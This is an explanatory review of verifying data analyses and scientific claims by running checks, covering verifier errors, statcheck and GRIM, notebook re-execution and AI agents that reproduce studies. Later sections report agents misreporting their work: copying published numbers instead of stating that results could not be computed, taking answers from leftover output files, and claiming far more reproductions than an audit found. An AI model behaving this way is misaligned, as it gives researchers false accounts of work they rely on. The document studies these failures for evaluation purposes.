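# Checking data analyses and scientific claims by running them: methods, evidence and limits

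## What it means to judge an analysis by running it

A data analysis turns recorded observations into numbers, figures and conclusions, and a scientific report presents those conclusions to other people. Before anyone relies on them, somebody has to judge whether the work is right. Peer reviewers, supervisors and examiners do this mostly by reading. Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, now also do a good deal of this judging, and developers use their judgments to compare AI systems, filter data and train new models.

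Verification-based judging means running procedures to check an analysis and basing the verdict on their results. A judge can recompute a percentage from the counts in a table, rerun the author's script, query the database behind a claim, redo the algebra or simulate the process that the report describes. A verdict that a person or a model reaches by reading alone is an impression-based judgment. Impressions are often correct, but a wrong analysis can read exactly like a right one.

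### Judges that read and judges that run

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the reading judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under judgment, C is any material supplied with it (a scoring guide, a reference answer, part of a log) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge receives only x and C, so it cannot detect when an analysis that looks complete disagrees with the files, the database or the output of the analysis's own code. It also cannot settle a fact that lies outside both the supplied material and the model's own knowledge, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information.

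A judge that runs things works in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or executing a script, adds the result to what it has found so far, and then either acts again or gives its verdict. You et al. define this kind of judge fairly broadly, including one that reconsiders after reading another judge's objections, even if it runs no program on the work. Asking several models the same question and counting their votes does not qualify.

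*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same language model to judge attempts in two ways, by reading their transcripts and by running checks in a restored copy of each attempt's final files. The attempts came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line, with five recorded attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed, the model picked a passing attempt on 24 by reading and on 30 when it could run checks. Of the 180 reading scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so they barely separated good attempts from bad ones. The comparison may be uneven, because a task counted as a success if a passing attempt was among those tied for the top rank, and a judge with five grades to give will tie more often than one that scores in decimals. Attaching the system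 to an agent still at work made the run take about ten times as long.

*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a gap of similar size for tasks in ordinary desktop software. Over 120 attempts, a hard-coded program that inspected the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113, while a language model that read the record of each attempt agreed on 95. Many of the agents' mistakes make little visible difference on screen. For example, when an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screen still looks about right.

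### Why mathematics and code came first

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) note in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that early work on training models with automatic checks concentrated on mathematics and coding, where a fixed procedure gives a nearly perfect signal. A program can extract the final line of a mathematics solution and compare it with a known answer, or run submitted code on test inputs and check the output. Lean, a proof checker, confirms mechanically that a formal proof establishes its formal statement. It cannot certify that the statement captures the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*.

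*Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers a rough test for whether a task is specified well enough to be judged by running a program. Two experts read the task description and each writes a program to verify solutions; anyone who passes one program should also pass the other. School mathematics nearly meets this standard, but science questions fit it less well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used symbolic comparison for mathematics and execution for code, but for science it used a small language model to decide whether a response implied the reference answer, because fixed rules could not handle such open-ended answers. Checking a science answer may also be no easier than producing one, because both take essentially the same knowledge when the question is specialised, according to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025).

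A data analysis is even harder to judge. There is often no reference answer, because people analyse data to learn something that nobody yet knows. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for training data-analysis agents, uses the usual compromise, in which a model judge compares the result with a reference answer where one exists and otherwise scores relevance, analytical depth and logical soundness. A reference answer for a single dataset can also mislead. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of particle-physics analyses, points out that on one simulated dataset a guess can land on the true value while a sound analysis misses it because of a random fluctuation. It therefore freezes each analysis and runs it on many datasets whose true values stay hidden.

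Competent analysts can also reasonably disagree about analytical choices, such as whom to exclude or which statistical model to fit, and these choices affect the results. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people independently reanalyse the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original to within 0.05 of Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, but 74% reached the same conclusion. A judge that required the published number would therefore have failed many analyses that supported the published finding. *SCIRIGOR* (2026) warns of this and of the opposite error, accepting a conclusion that sounds correct but has no support. In its tests of AI agents, the agents' claims matched their own results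 91.8% of the time when the results were faithful to the scientific target and 91.0% of the time when they were not. So checking an agent's conclusions against its reported results reveals almost nothing about whether those results are right.

Finally, a program can check only some of a report's claims. It can test whether average waiting time fell from 41 to 36 minutes, but not whether the new booking system therefore deserves wider use, so judges often split a report into atomic claims, each with a single thing to confirm or refute. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, give an example from programs that search for equations to fit data. Held-out data can show that an equation predicts well, but the claim that it is the true physical law, rather than one of many expressions that fit the sample, goes untested. Ding and colleagues complain that the untested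 claim tends to gain credibility from the tested one.

### Checks and their errors

A check is a procedure that a program runs and whose result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the work. Every check has an oracle, meaning whatever it treats as the source of the right answer: an answer key, a calculator, a simulator, a second implementation. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), for example, the checking programs recompute reference values with independently written Python code and compare an agent's numbers against those. An oracle can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that faulty reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. (Plesner and colleagues use "oracle" differently, for an ideal judge that nobody has.)

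The tolerance is the largest difference from the expected value that a check still counts as a match. The 0.05 margin in the social-science study was a tolerance. When the researchers made it four times wider, the share of matching results rose from 34% to 57%, with no change in any analysis. A relative tolerance grows with the expected value, so it can accept wrong answers when that value is large. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, examined a mathematics checker with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, or one part in ten thousand. The checker rejects 501 when the expected answer is 500 but accepts 10,001 when the expected answer is 10,000, and it accepted every off-by-one answer above that size.

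Accepting 10,001 is a false accept: the check passes work that is wrong. A false reject fails work that is right, and its causes can be trivial. In one checker that Xin tested, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the wrongful rejections, so a correct answer could fail because of a full stop at the end. Many papers call the two errors false positives and false negatives. To see how the rates come out, take some invented counts for a check on 200 analyses:

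| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analysis is right | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Analysis is wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The false accept rate is 20 out of the 80 wrong analyses, or 25%. The false reject rate is 12 out of the 120 right ones, or 10%. Of the 128 analyses the check accepts, 20 are wrong, or about 16%. Unlike the two error rates, this share depends on how many of the analyses being checked are wrong. If the same check were run on 20 right analyses and 180 wrong ones, it would accept about 18 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so 71% of what it accepted would be wrong. Filling in such a table requires some other way of knowing which analyses are right.

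A check can also crash or run out of time and return no verdict, and Xin argues for counting these cases separately. One of the checkers in the study gave a verdict on only 87.3% of its inputs, but every verdict was correct. The six tasks that Sun and colleagues' running judge got wrong split the same way. It accepted a failing attempt in two, rejected the only passing attempt in two because it read a clause of the task too literally, and could not run the decisive check in the other two.

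A semi-verifiable task is one where programs can check part of what makes an answer good and the rest needs judgment. Most data analyses are like this. Papers use the term differently. Plesner and colleagues apply it to rewards in which a model scores an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, whether or not any program checks anything. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it in a sense closer to the one here, but applies it to a whole dataset in which a program can check some answers and cannot reliably check others, such as those that are entire inequalities.

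### Two uses of a verdict

One use of a judge is to choose among several answers. A model makes N attempts at the same task, and the system submits one that the judge accepts. If the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, its chance of success is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). The table above gives a = 108/200 = 0.54 and s = 128/200 = 0.64, so the system succeeds 54% of the time with one attempt and 84% with five. The chance that at least one of five attempts is right is 99%, but more attempts cannot raise the success rate above 84%, because 16% of accepted attempts are wrong. This arithmetic assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but real tasks vary. Iyengar found that a model which solved 27% of mathematics problems on average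 would find a right answer to 61% of them in ten tries, whereas a calculation that assumes equal difficulty predicts 96%.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model answers a question several times, a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the successful ones more probable. In the version that Gupta and Joshi describe, the procedure takes each answer's score, subtracts the average for the group of answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, each of the two gets about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. Because the procedure uses only the checker's scores, it reinforces incorrect answers that the checker accepts as well as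 correct ones.

The same checker can be good enough for training a model but poor for choosing among its answers. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested this by deliberately degrading the checker of a small language model's answers to school mathematics problems. With a perfect checker, choosing among 32 answers raised accuracy from 21% to 77%. Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random cut that to 53%. Training hardly suffered from the same noise: two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain that an exact checker gave. Random errors largely average out over thousands of training answers, whereas selection depends on the one top-ranked answer. When the checker looked only at the format of the answer, selection became useless, and training kept only 30% and 16% of the gain while the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time. These are two runs of one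 small model, but the contrast between random and systematic errors matters for checking data analyses, where errors are seldom random.

### What each check needs

The checks a judge can run depend on the materials it has. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) sorted 420 atomic claims from 20 papers that had proved difficult to reproduce. For 212 claims the data were unavailable, and for another 47 the paper and its documentation did not specify which analysis to run. It therefore makes sense to take the checks in order of what they require.

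The least demanding checks need only the paper's text, because its printed statistics often constrain one another. With the code and data, a judge can try re-execution, which means running the original code on the original data and comparing the output with the reported results. This may also require random seeds or execution records. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Code can also run without reporting an error and still produce a wrong result, which is called a silent error. With the data, a judge can write a new analysis to test a reported claim (a reanalysis) and vary the analytical choices. It can also trace provenance, the record of which run, file and computation produced a reported number.

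Checking formulas requires a computer algebra system, software such as SymPy or Mathematica that manipulates symbols as well as numbers. The most demanding checks need a model of the world, usually a simulator, to supply an answer that the report alone cannot. A person or an AI model judges whatever these checks can't settle, and developers who want to train on both the check results and the judgments combine them in a hybrid reward.

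## Recomputing reported statistics from the text of a paper

Printed statistical results are usually redundant. Suppose a paper compares two groups and reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .036". The t is a test statistic, here the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which for two groups is the number of participants minus two. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if there were no real difference. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when p is below .05. The t and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it and compare it with the printed one without seeing the data.

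### How statcheck works

The free program statcheck recomputes p-values from the text of a whole paper. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes its four steps. The program converts the paper to plain text. It then searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format and extracts the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value. It recomputes p from the first two, assuming a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. It then compares the recomputed p with the reported one.

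Statcheck allows for rounding of the reported test statistic. A t reported as 2.0 could have been any value from 1.95 to 2.05, and with 28 degrees of freedom those limits give p-values of .0613 and .0498. So statcheck accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", although a t of exactly 2 gives .055.

If a paper reports t(28) = 2.20 with p = .01, the unrounded t lies between 2.195 and 2.205, so p should be between .0358 and .0366. The reported p is wrong, but the conclusion stands because both values are below .05. If a paper reports t(28) = 1.90 with p = .04, the recomputed p is about .068, so the effect reported as significant is not significant at the .05 level. Nuijten and colleagues call this second kind of mismatch a gross inconsistency. Neither kind shows which number is wrong. For example, if an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency even though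 the reported p-value is correct.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of them. Of those articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency, and 12.9% had at least one that changed a conclusion. The rates per p-value were much lower (9.7% and 1.4%), but the median article reported 11 tests, any of which could be inconsistent.

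Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Authors may have rounded p-values down on purpose or checked welcome results less carefully, or journals may have preferred papers whose errors happened to produce significance. The survey can't separate these explanations. It found that errors had not become more common since 1985.

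### The dispute over its accuracy

Schmidt objected, in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), that the program cannot handle corrected p-values. Running several tests raises the chance of a false positive, so some researchers multiply each p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, t(28) = 2.20 would be reported with p = .11, and statcheck would wrongly flag a gross inconsistency. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, points out that the program can also make the opposite error, passing uncorrected p-values that should have been corrected.

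Nuijten and colleagues had considered corrections too rare to matter, because the word "Bonferroni", the name of the most common one, appeared in only 0.3% of their articles. In a follow-up, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they conceded that corrections were more common than that, but denied that they explained the high error rate. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reproduces the counts. Of 798 inconsistencies in articles selected to study corrections, 97 (12%) were associated with one. For the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, which adjusts for repeated measurements of the same people, the share was a third. These counts support the survey's defence of its overall error rate, but a correction may still explain an inconsistency in a single paper.

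One-sided tests, which look for a difference in one predicted direction, cause a different problem. They halve the p-value when the difference goes that way. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in an article, statcheck accepts any result that would be consistent as a one-sided test. A two-sided test reported as t(28) = 1.90, p = .03 could therefore pass because one of those words describes another analysis.

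The follow-up measured the effect of this rule on 685 results that people had also checked by hand. Without the word search, statcheck flagged 60 results, 26 of them wrongly, and missed no inconsistencies. With it, statcheck flagged 48, 19 of them wrongly, and missed five inconsistencies. Overall accuracy was above 96% either way, mostly because the great majority of results were consistent and statcheck did not flag them, but about four in ten flags were wrong.

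Much of that depends on what counts as an error. Of the 26 wrong flags, seven concerned "p = .000", which is impossible as an exact value, and 11 concerned results where the authors had corrected the p-value but printed uncorrected degrees of freedom. Counting those 18 as real reporting errors leaves eight wrong flags out of 60. (Pleunes recalculated the study's percentages and found a wrong count in its table, which Nuijten and colleagues have since fixed.)

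Critics and defenders also disagree about how to treat results that statcheck fails to extract. The follow-up put the program's sensitivity, the share of real inconsistencies it flags, between 85% and 100%. Böschen reports that Schmidt put it at 52% by also counting errors in the results that statcheck had failed to extract. Both figures are defensible, but someone judging whether a paper is free of inconsistencies needs Schmidt's. Published estimates of the share of results extracted, based on nearly the same set of articles, range from 58% in *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* to 68% in the original survey.

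Böschen used 187 invented snippets of text to test where statcheck fails to extract results. Statcheck missed a result if it contained any one of three formatting changes: a semicolon in place of a comma, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or a second space after the comma. It also missed impossible values, such as a correlation of 1.2, which a checker ought to catch first. In another test, Böschen used each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters as the name of the statistic, and statcheck treated 43 of them as chi-square, a statistic for comparing counts. Böschen develops a competing tool, and invented snippets cannot show how often these formats occur in print. But they do show that when statcheck reports no errors, it may simply have found no results it could read.

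### Use in peer review

Some publishers run statcheck before publication. PsychOpen, a European psychology publisher, asks authors to correct any inconsistencies the program finds. The best evidence that this helps comes from *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline*, a preregistered comparison of two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar control journals. It covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics, and linked adoption to a steep fall in inconsistent p-values. The study was not randomized, so other reforms at the adopting journals may have contributed.

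*The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* found no evidence that digital tools for statistical review were effective, but it used retractions to assess journals. A mistyped p-value rarely leads to a retraction, so this result provides little evidence about whether statcheck removes the errors it is designed to detect.

### Averages that cannot exist

Many papers report averages without any statistical test. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers introduced in *The GRIM Test*, checks whether an average of whole numbers is possible for the stated sample size. Suppose 25 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7 and the paper reports an average of 3.45. The answers add up to a whole number, so possible averages are 1/25, or 0.04, apart. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set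 of 25 answers can average 3.45.

The test loses power as samples grow. With 25 answers, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test has about a three-in-four chance of detecting a random error in the decimals. With 80 answers the chance is one in five, and with 100 or more every two-decimal average is possible. The test also depends on using the correct number of answers. An average of 3.45 is impossible with 25 answers, but it is possible with 22 (76/22) if three people skipped the question, or with 75 (259/75) if each person's score was itself the average of three questions.

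Brown and Heathers looked at 260 articles and could test 71. About half of those (36) appeared to contain at least one impossible average. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations. Its inventor, Anaya, relied on simulations, which Allard later replaced with simple algebra. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the total of a set of whole numbers and the total of their squares must also be both odd or both even. For example, 25 whole-number answers can average 3.44 if they total 86. A sample standard deviation of 1.02 would then put the total of their squares between 320.57 and 321.06, allowing for rounding, so it would have to be 321. Because 86 is even and 321 is odd, no such set of answers can have both that average and that standard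 deviation.

If a paper prints its counts, a judge can recompute the test statistic. One paper gave the same chi-square value, 20.06, for two different comparisons among 72 people. The arithmetic supports both results, though Pleunes suspected an error and the repetition looks like a copying mistake. In the first comparison, 55 of the 72 had chosen one of two candidates, and testing that against an even split gives 20.06. The second compared 84% of one group with 32% of another. Groups of 38 and 34 fit the reported percentages and totals, and they also give 20.06.

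### Reading tables and free text

Statcheck skips most tables, where many papers put their main results. Böschen (2026), in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser*, describes a program that turns each table into lines of text, uses the footnotes to replace asterisks with the p-values they stand for, and recomputes p where it can. It often has to work out values the table doesn't report. For a table of correlations, it takes the sample size from the caption or footnote and subtracts two to get the degrees of freedom, which gives too high a number if some answers are missing. For a regression table, it divides each coefficient by its standard error and treats the result as a test statistic. The program works least well on PDF files, because it cannot recover their captions and footnotes.

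In one of Böschen's own demonstrations, a table gives a coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of .06 and p = .075. Text extraction turned the standard error into 0.6, so the program computes p = .84 and flags the entry. Allowing for rounding, the printed figures fit any p-value from about .023 to .077, so the reported one may well be right. The program would have flagged the entry even if the decimal had been read correctly, because it compares point values with a fixed tolerance of .02, and 0.12/.06 gives p = .046, which is .029 below the reported value and on the other side of .05.

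Language models handle varied wording better than statcheck does. Pleunes used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the numbers and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. On 40 articles, the model found 805 of 818 eligible results, or 98.4%. Statcheck's 61.2% came from a larger set that included eight articles with results in tables, which Pleunes left out, so the comparison favors the model. But even if the model had found nothing in those eight, it would still have found 805 results to statcheck's 685. By the stricter definition of an error, four of the model's 64 flags were wrong, three of them because it had confused "<" with ">".

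The same approach failed for GRIM. A larger model, GPT-4o, flagged 117 averages in 40 articles, but only 20 of them matched errors recorded in Brown and Heathers's notes. Those notes are incomplete, so some of the other 97 may be real errors, but 13 came from articles with no averages that GRIM can test. The numbers needed to check a t-test usually appear together in one sentence, whereas for GRIM the model must find the sample size, which may be paragraphs away, and work out whether the underlying answers were whole numbers. It often got this wrong.

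Fixed rules catch errors that language models miss. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, planted 40 breaches of a journal's guidelines in an invented manuscript. A short program using text patterns and arithmetic found 31, the best model found 36, and together they found all 40. Most of the breaches concerned format, so the result is better evidence that the two methods complement each other than of how well either would check statistics.

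Extraction errors can also distort research on statistical errors. A 2011 study reported that papers whose authors refused to share data contained more statistical errors. In *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, Claesen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same papers, using uncorrected statcheck output instead of the hand-checked results. The association was no longer significant, and its estimated direction reversed.

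### What a consistent result proves

Passing these checks means only that a result's printed numbers agree with each other. "t(28) = 2.20, p = .036" passes whether the researchers compared two groups of 15 or measured the same 15 people twice and should have used a different test. It also passes if they tried ten outcomes and reported the best one, or invented the t-value and looked up the matching p-value. As Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*, statcheck and GRIM cannot establish that a number came from the experiment it is supposed to describe. Establishing that requires the experiment's own output files. A judge has to rerun the analysis to find out whether the data give a t of 2.20.

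## Running the original code and notebooks again

Re-execution means running a study's original code on its original data again. It has six steps: find the code and data, rebuild the software environment, run everything in the right order, capture the outputs, match each output to a table or figure, and compare the values. In the large studies, most attempts fail before the last step.

### From the archive to the comparison

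The judge first needs the code and every file the code reads. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) tried to run 19 Jupyter notebooks by hand, all from papers that *Nature* published in 2024. A Jupyter notebook is a file that holds code in separate cells, along with explanatory text and saved outputs. Two notebooks ran and gave the expected results. Eleven stopped because a data file was missing from the archive and the paper did not link to it. Four failed because of problems with software libraries, and two were still unresolved after an hour of troubleshooting.

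The next step is to recreate the environment, which consists of the programming language, the libraries that the code calls, and the version of each. Python programmers usually list the libraries in a file for an installer to read. If the list gives no version numbers, the installer fetches the current releases. The code then stops with an error if a library's developers have since renamed a function it uses, and it may run but print a different number if they have changed a default setting. Listing exact versions helps only while those versions remain available, and one of the *Nature* notebooks required a version that no longer was. A container is safer because it packages the code with its libraries and system files.

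A notebook's author can run its cells in any order and any number of times, so running them once from top to bottom may not reproduce the saved results. Suppose one cell removes the slowest 5% of reaction times and the author ran it twice. The saved average then leaves out nearly 10% of the data, but anyone who runs the notebook from top to bottom removes only 5% and gets a different average. Programmers call this problem hidden state. The only sign of it may be a gap in the numbers that Jupyter prints beside the cells to show the order in which they ran.

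When an archive has several scripts, they also have to be run in a certain order, which is often not written down. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one script that creates a dataset and another that loads it to draw a figure, so running the second script first gives an error or a wrong figure. Other scripts show a figure on screen without saving it, so the judge has to add a line that saves it to a file. The judge must then match the outputs to the reported results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an AI agent computed the same accuracy measure for four analyses and then submitted the value for the wrong one.

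How closely the values should agree depends on whether the analysis involves chance. An ordinary regression has no random step, so a rerun should match the paper to the last printed digit, apart from rounding. (Rounding can itself go wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-BENCH*, mention a value of 3.848 that a paper printed as 3.9, probably because someone had rounded it to 3.85 first.)

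Other analyses use random numbers, for example to split the data or to set a model's initial values. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed in the same software gives the same sequence. If the authors recorded no seed, the judge needs to know how much the result varies between runs. Suppose a model's accuracy across seeds follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points, and 95% of pairs differ by less than 1.4 points. A judge who allowed a difference of only 0.1 points would reject about nine in ten correct reruns.

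### How many notebooks run

Samuel and Mietchen (2023) automated the process in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*. Their program searched an archive of biomedical articles for papers that mention both Jupyter and GitHub, a website for sharing code. It downloaded the notebooks, installed the libraries the authors had listed, ran the code and compared the new outputs with the saved ones.

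| Stage | Notebooks | Share of the row above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found on GitHub | 27,271 | |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 83% |
| Came with a standard list of libraries | 15,817 | 70% |
| All listed libraries installed | 10,388 | 66% |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 | 12% |
| Gave identical results | 879 | 73% |

The 879 identical notebooks are 73% of those that ran, 8% of those whose libraries installed and 4% of all the Python notebooks, so a reproducibility rate means little unless the denominator is given. The failure rate was highest after installation, when 88% of the notebooks whose libraries had installed stopped with an error. Samuel and Mietchen attributed most of the failures to poorly documented libraries. They had found a similar rate two years earlier in the first run of their program, reported in 2022, when 245 of the 2,684 notebooks whose libraries installed (9%) gave identical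 results.

The largest notebook study, whose main figures Kashiwa and colleagues quote, covered 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub, on any subject. Of these, 208,323 (24%) ran to the end and 34,836 (4%) gave the same results. Many of the notebooks in the study were course exercises that nobody meant to preserve.

The 24% is three times the biomedical figure, where 8% of the notebooks with a list of libraries ran, but this doesn't show that biomedical researchers write worse code. Most of the GitHub notebooks came with no list, and the researchers ran those in an environment that already contained the common scientific libraries. Only 31% of them failed because a library was missing, compared with 45% of the notebooks that came with their own list. In a follow-up, the team installed the current versions of nearly all popular libraries. Missing-library errors fell, but errors typical of changed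 libraries rose, and the share of notebooks that ran hardly changed.

The 4% is low partly because the comparison was strict. The program compared outputs character by character, so a new date or a different memory address counted as a different result. Ignoring such details in the follow-up nearly doubled the share of matches. The highest rate was 15%, but that comparison ignored images, so it would have passed a notebook that drew a different graph.

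Hidden state probably explains some of the other mismatches. Among notebooks whose cell numbers showed a clear order, 36% had cells out of sequence and 77% had gaps in the numbering. A gap is only a warning sign, since the missing step may have changed nothing.

### Agents that rerun studies

Much of this work is tedious troubleshooting, so it suits AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, but early results were poor. Hu and colleagues gave agents 112 social-science papers with their code and data, and asked them to score each paper from 1 (main findings irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). Scores of 2 and 3 meant minor problems in the code and in the reporting. The correct scores came from reports by people who had already tried to reproduce the papers. The best existing agent gave the correct score for 21.4% of papers, below the 25% expected from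 random guessing. An improved agent that Hu and colleagues built reached 36.6%.

PaperRepro, from March 2026, divides the job among several agents. One installs the software and plans the order of the scripts, a second runs them and edits copies so that every result is saved to a file, and a third compares those files with images of the paper's tables and figures. It scored 44.6% on the same papers, only slightly more than the 42.9% a program could have scored by always answering 4, which was the correct answer for 48 of the 112 papers. After Zhang and colleagues corrected errors in the benchmark, PaperRepro scored 50.9%, and always answering 4 would have scored 45.5%.

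PaperRepro used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models do far better. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with each task asking for a particular result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got everything right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. The tasks favoured the agents, since nearly all of them concerned results that people had already reproduced three times with identical output.

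The other ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the archive. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the printed number instead of reporting that they could not compute it. Instructions to favour results close to the published ones lowered Codex's accuracy to 60.0%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but withholding the published numbers until the run is over is an easy remedy.

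Agents have improved quickly on CORE-Bench, an older test built from archives that are known to run. The best score on its hardest level was 51.1% in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). By June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues had an agent that solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others missed only one. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks in one agent program and 95% in another, so the software around the model mattered a great deal. Agents that diagnosed an error and made a targeted repair succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was the same on tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

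Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents help people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long, which probably understates the difference because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit.

Machine-learning papers are harder, partly because repeating a result can take many hours on specialised processors. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, picked one result from each of 100 recent papers and fixed the target value and tolerance in advance. The strongest of their four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much better when it had more of the authors' materials:

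| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code, data and the trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, so the agent trained the model again | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, so the agent wrote it from the paper | 33 | 4 (12%) |

The task in the last row is no longer re-execution, and another agent scored slightly higher on it, at 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents might well score higher. Nobody had reproduced these papers on the same machines beforehand. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the paper's method but its results still fell outside the tolerance, and the researchers could not separate the agent's mistakes from the effects of different seeds and hardware.

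The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They reported 128 reproductions, but the audit found only 73 in total. The auditor, also a language model, traced reported numbers back to the logs and recomputed them where necessary. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes where the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 where the auditor found 27.

### How much to read into the outcome

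A failed run is usually weak evidence against a finding. PaperRepro classified 49 of the 112 social-science papers as irreproducible. According to the human reports, 17 of them were irreproducible and the main findings of the other 32 had been reproduced (though two of those 32 labels may be wrong). In 27 of the 32 cases, PaperRepro had failed to set up the software, chosen the wrong script or running order, or been unable to match the output files to the results. A paper it classified as irreproducible therefore had only a 35% chance (17 of 49) of being so, compared with 18% (20 of 112) for the whole set.

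The outcome also depends on who or what runs the code. In Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, Claude Code got an answer from every archive, while Codex got no answer on 18% of the tasks, even though both had the same code and data.

If a run fails because a file or library is missing, the archive is incomplete and the finding remains unchecked. A run that finishes but gives a different number is much stronger evidence against the finding, especially if the analysis has no random step and the judge used the original library versions. Even then, the paper may report the output of an older script, and the finding may still hold once the number is corrected.

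A successful run shows that this code, applied to these data, gives these numbers, but only if the agent actually ran the code. Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 of the original CORE-Bench tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an output file left in the archive. On the benchmark's social-science papers, Alizadeh and colleagues' two agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. After the researchers removed those details, the scores fell to 89% and 77%, which suggests that the agents had found some of the answers without computing them.

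A match also doesn't show that the code is right. Hu and colleagues cite a study whose code assigned zero both to people recorded as white and to people recorded as "other". Rerunning that code repeats the mistake without an error message. When other researchers corrected the mistake, the study's main findings changed significantly.

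## Errors in analyses that run without complaint

Re-execution cannot find a silent error, because it only compares the output with the authors' own result. To find one, a judge needs information from outside the program: the data, the documentation, or the question the analysis should have answered.

Having an AI agent redo the work from scratch may not help either. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents attempted each software repair five times. Where an agent's repairs looked finished but were wrong, the five versions were nearly identical, so the agent had misread the task the same way each time. Switching models helps only sometimes. Sixteen tasks were a problem for just one of the four models, but all four failed eight others on every run.

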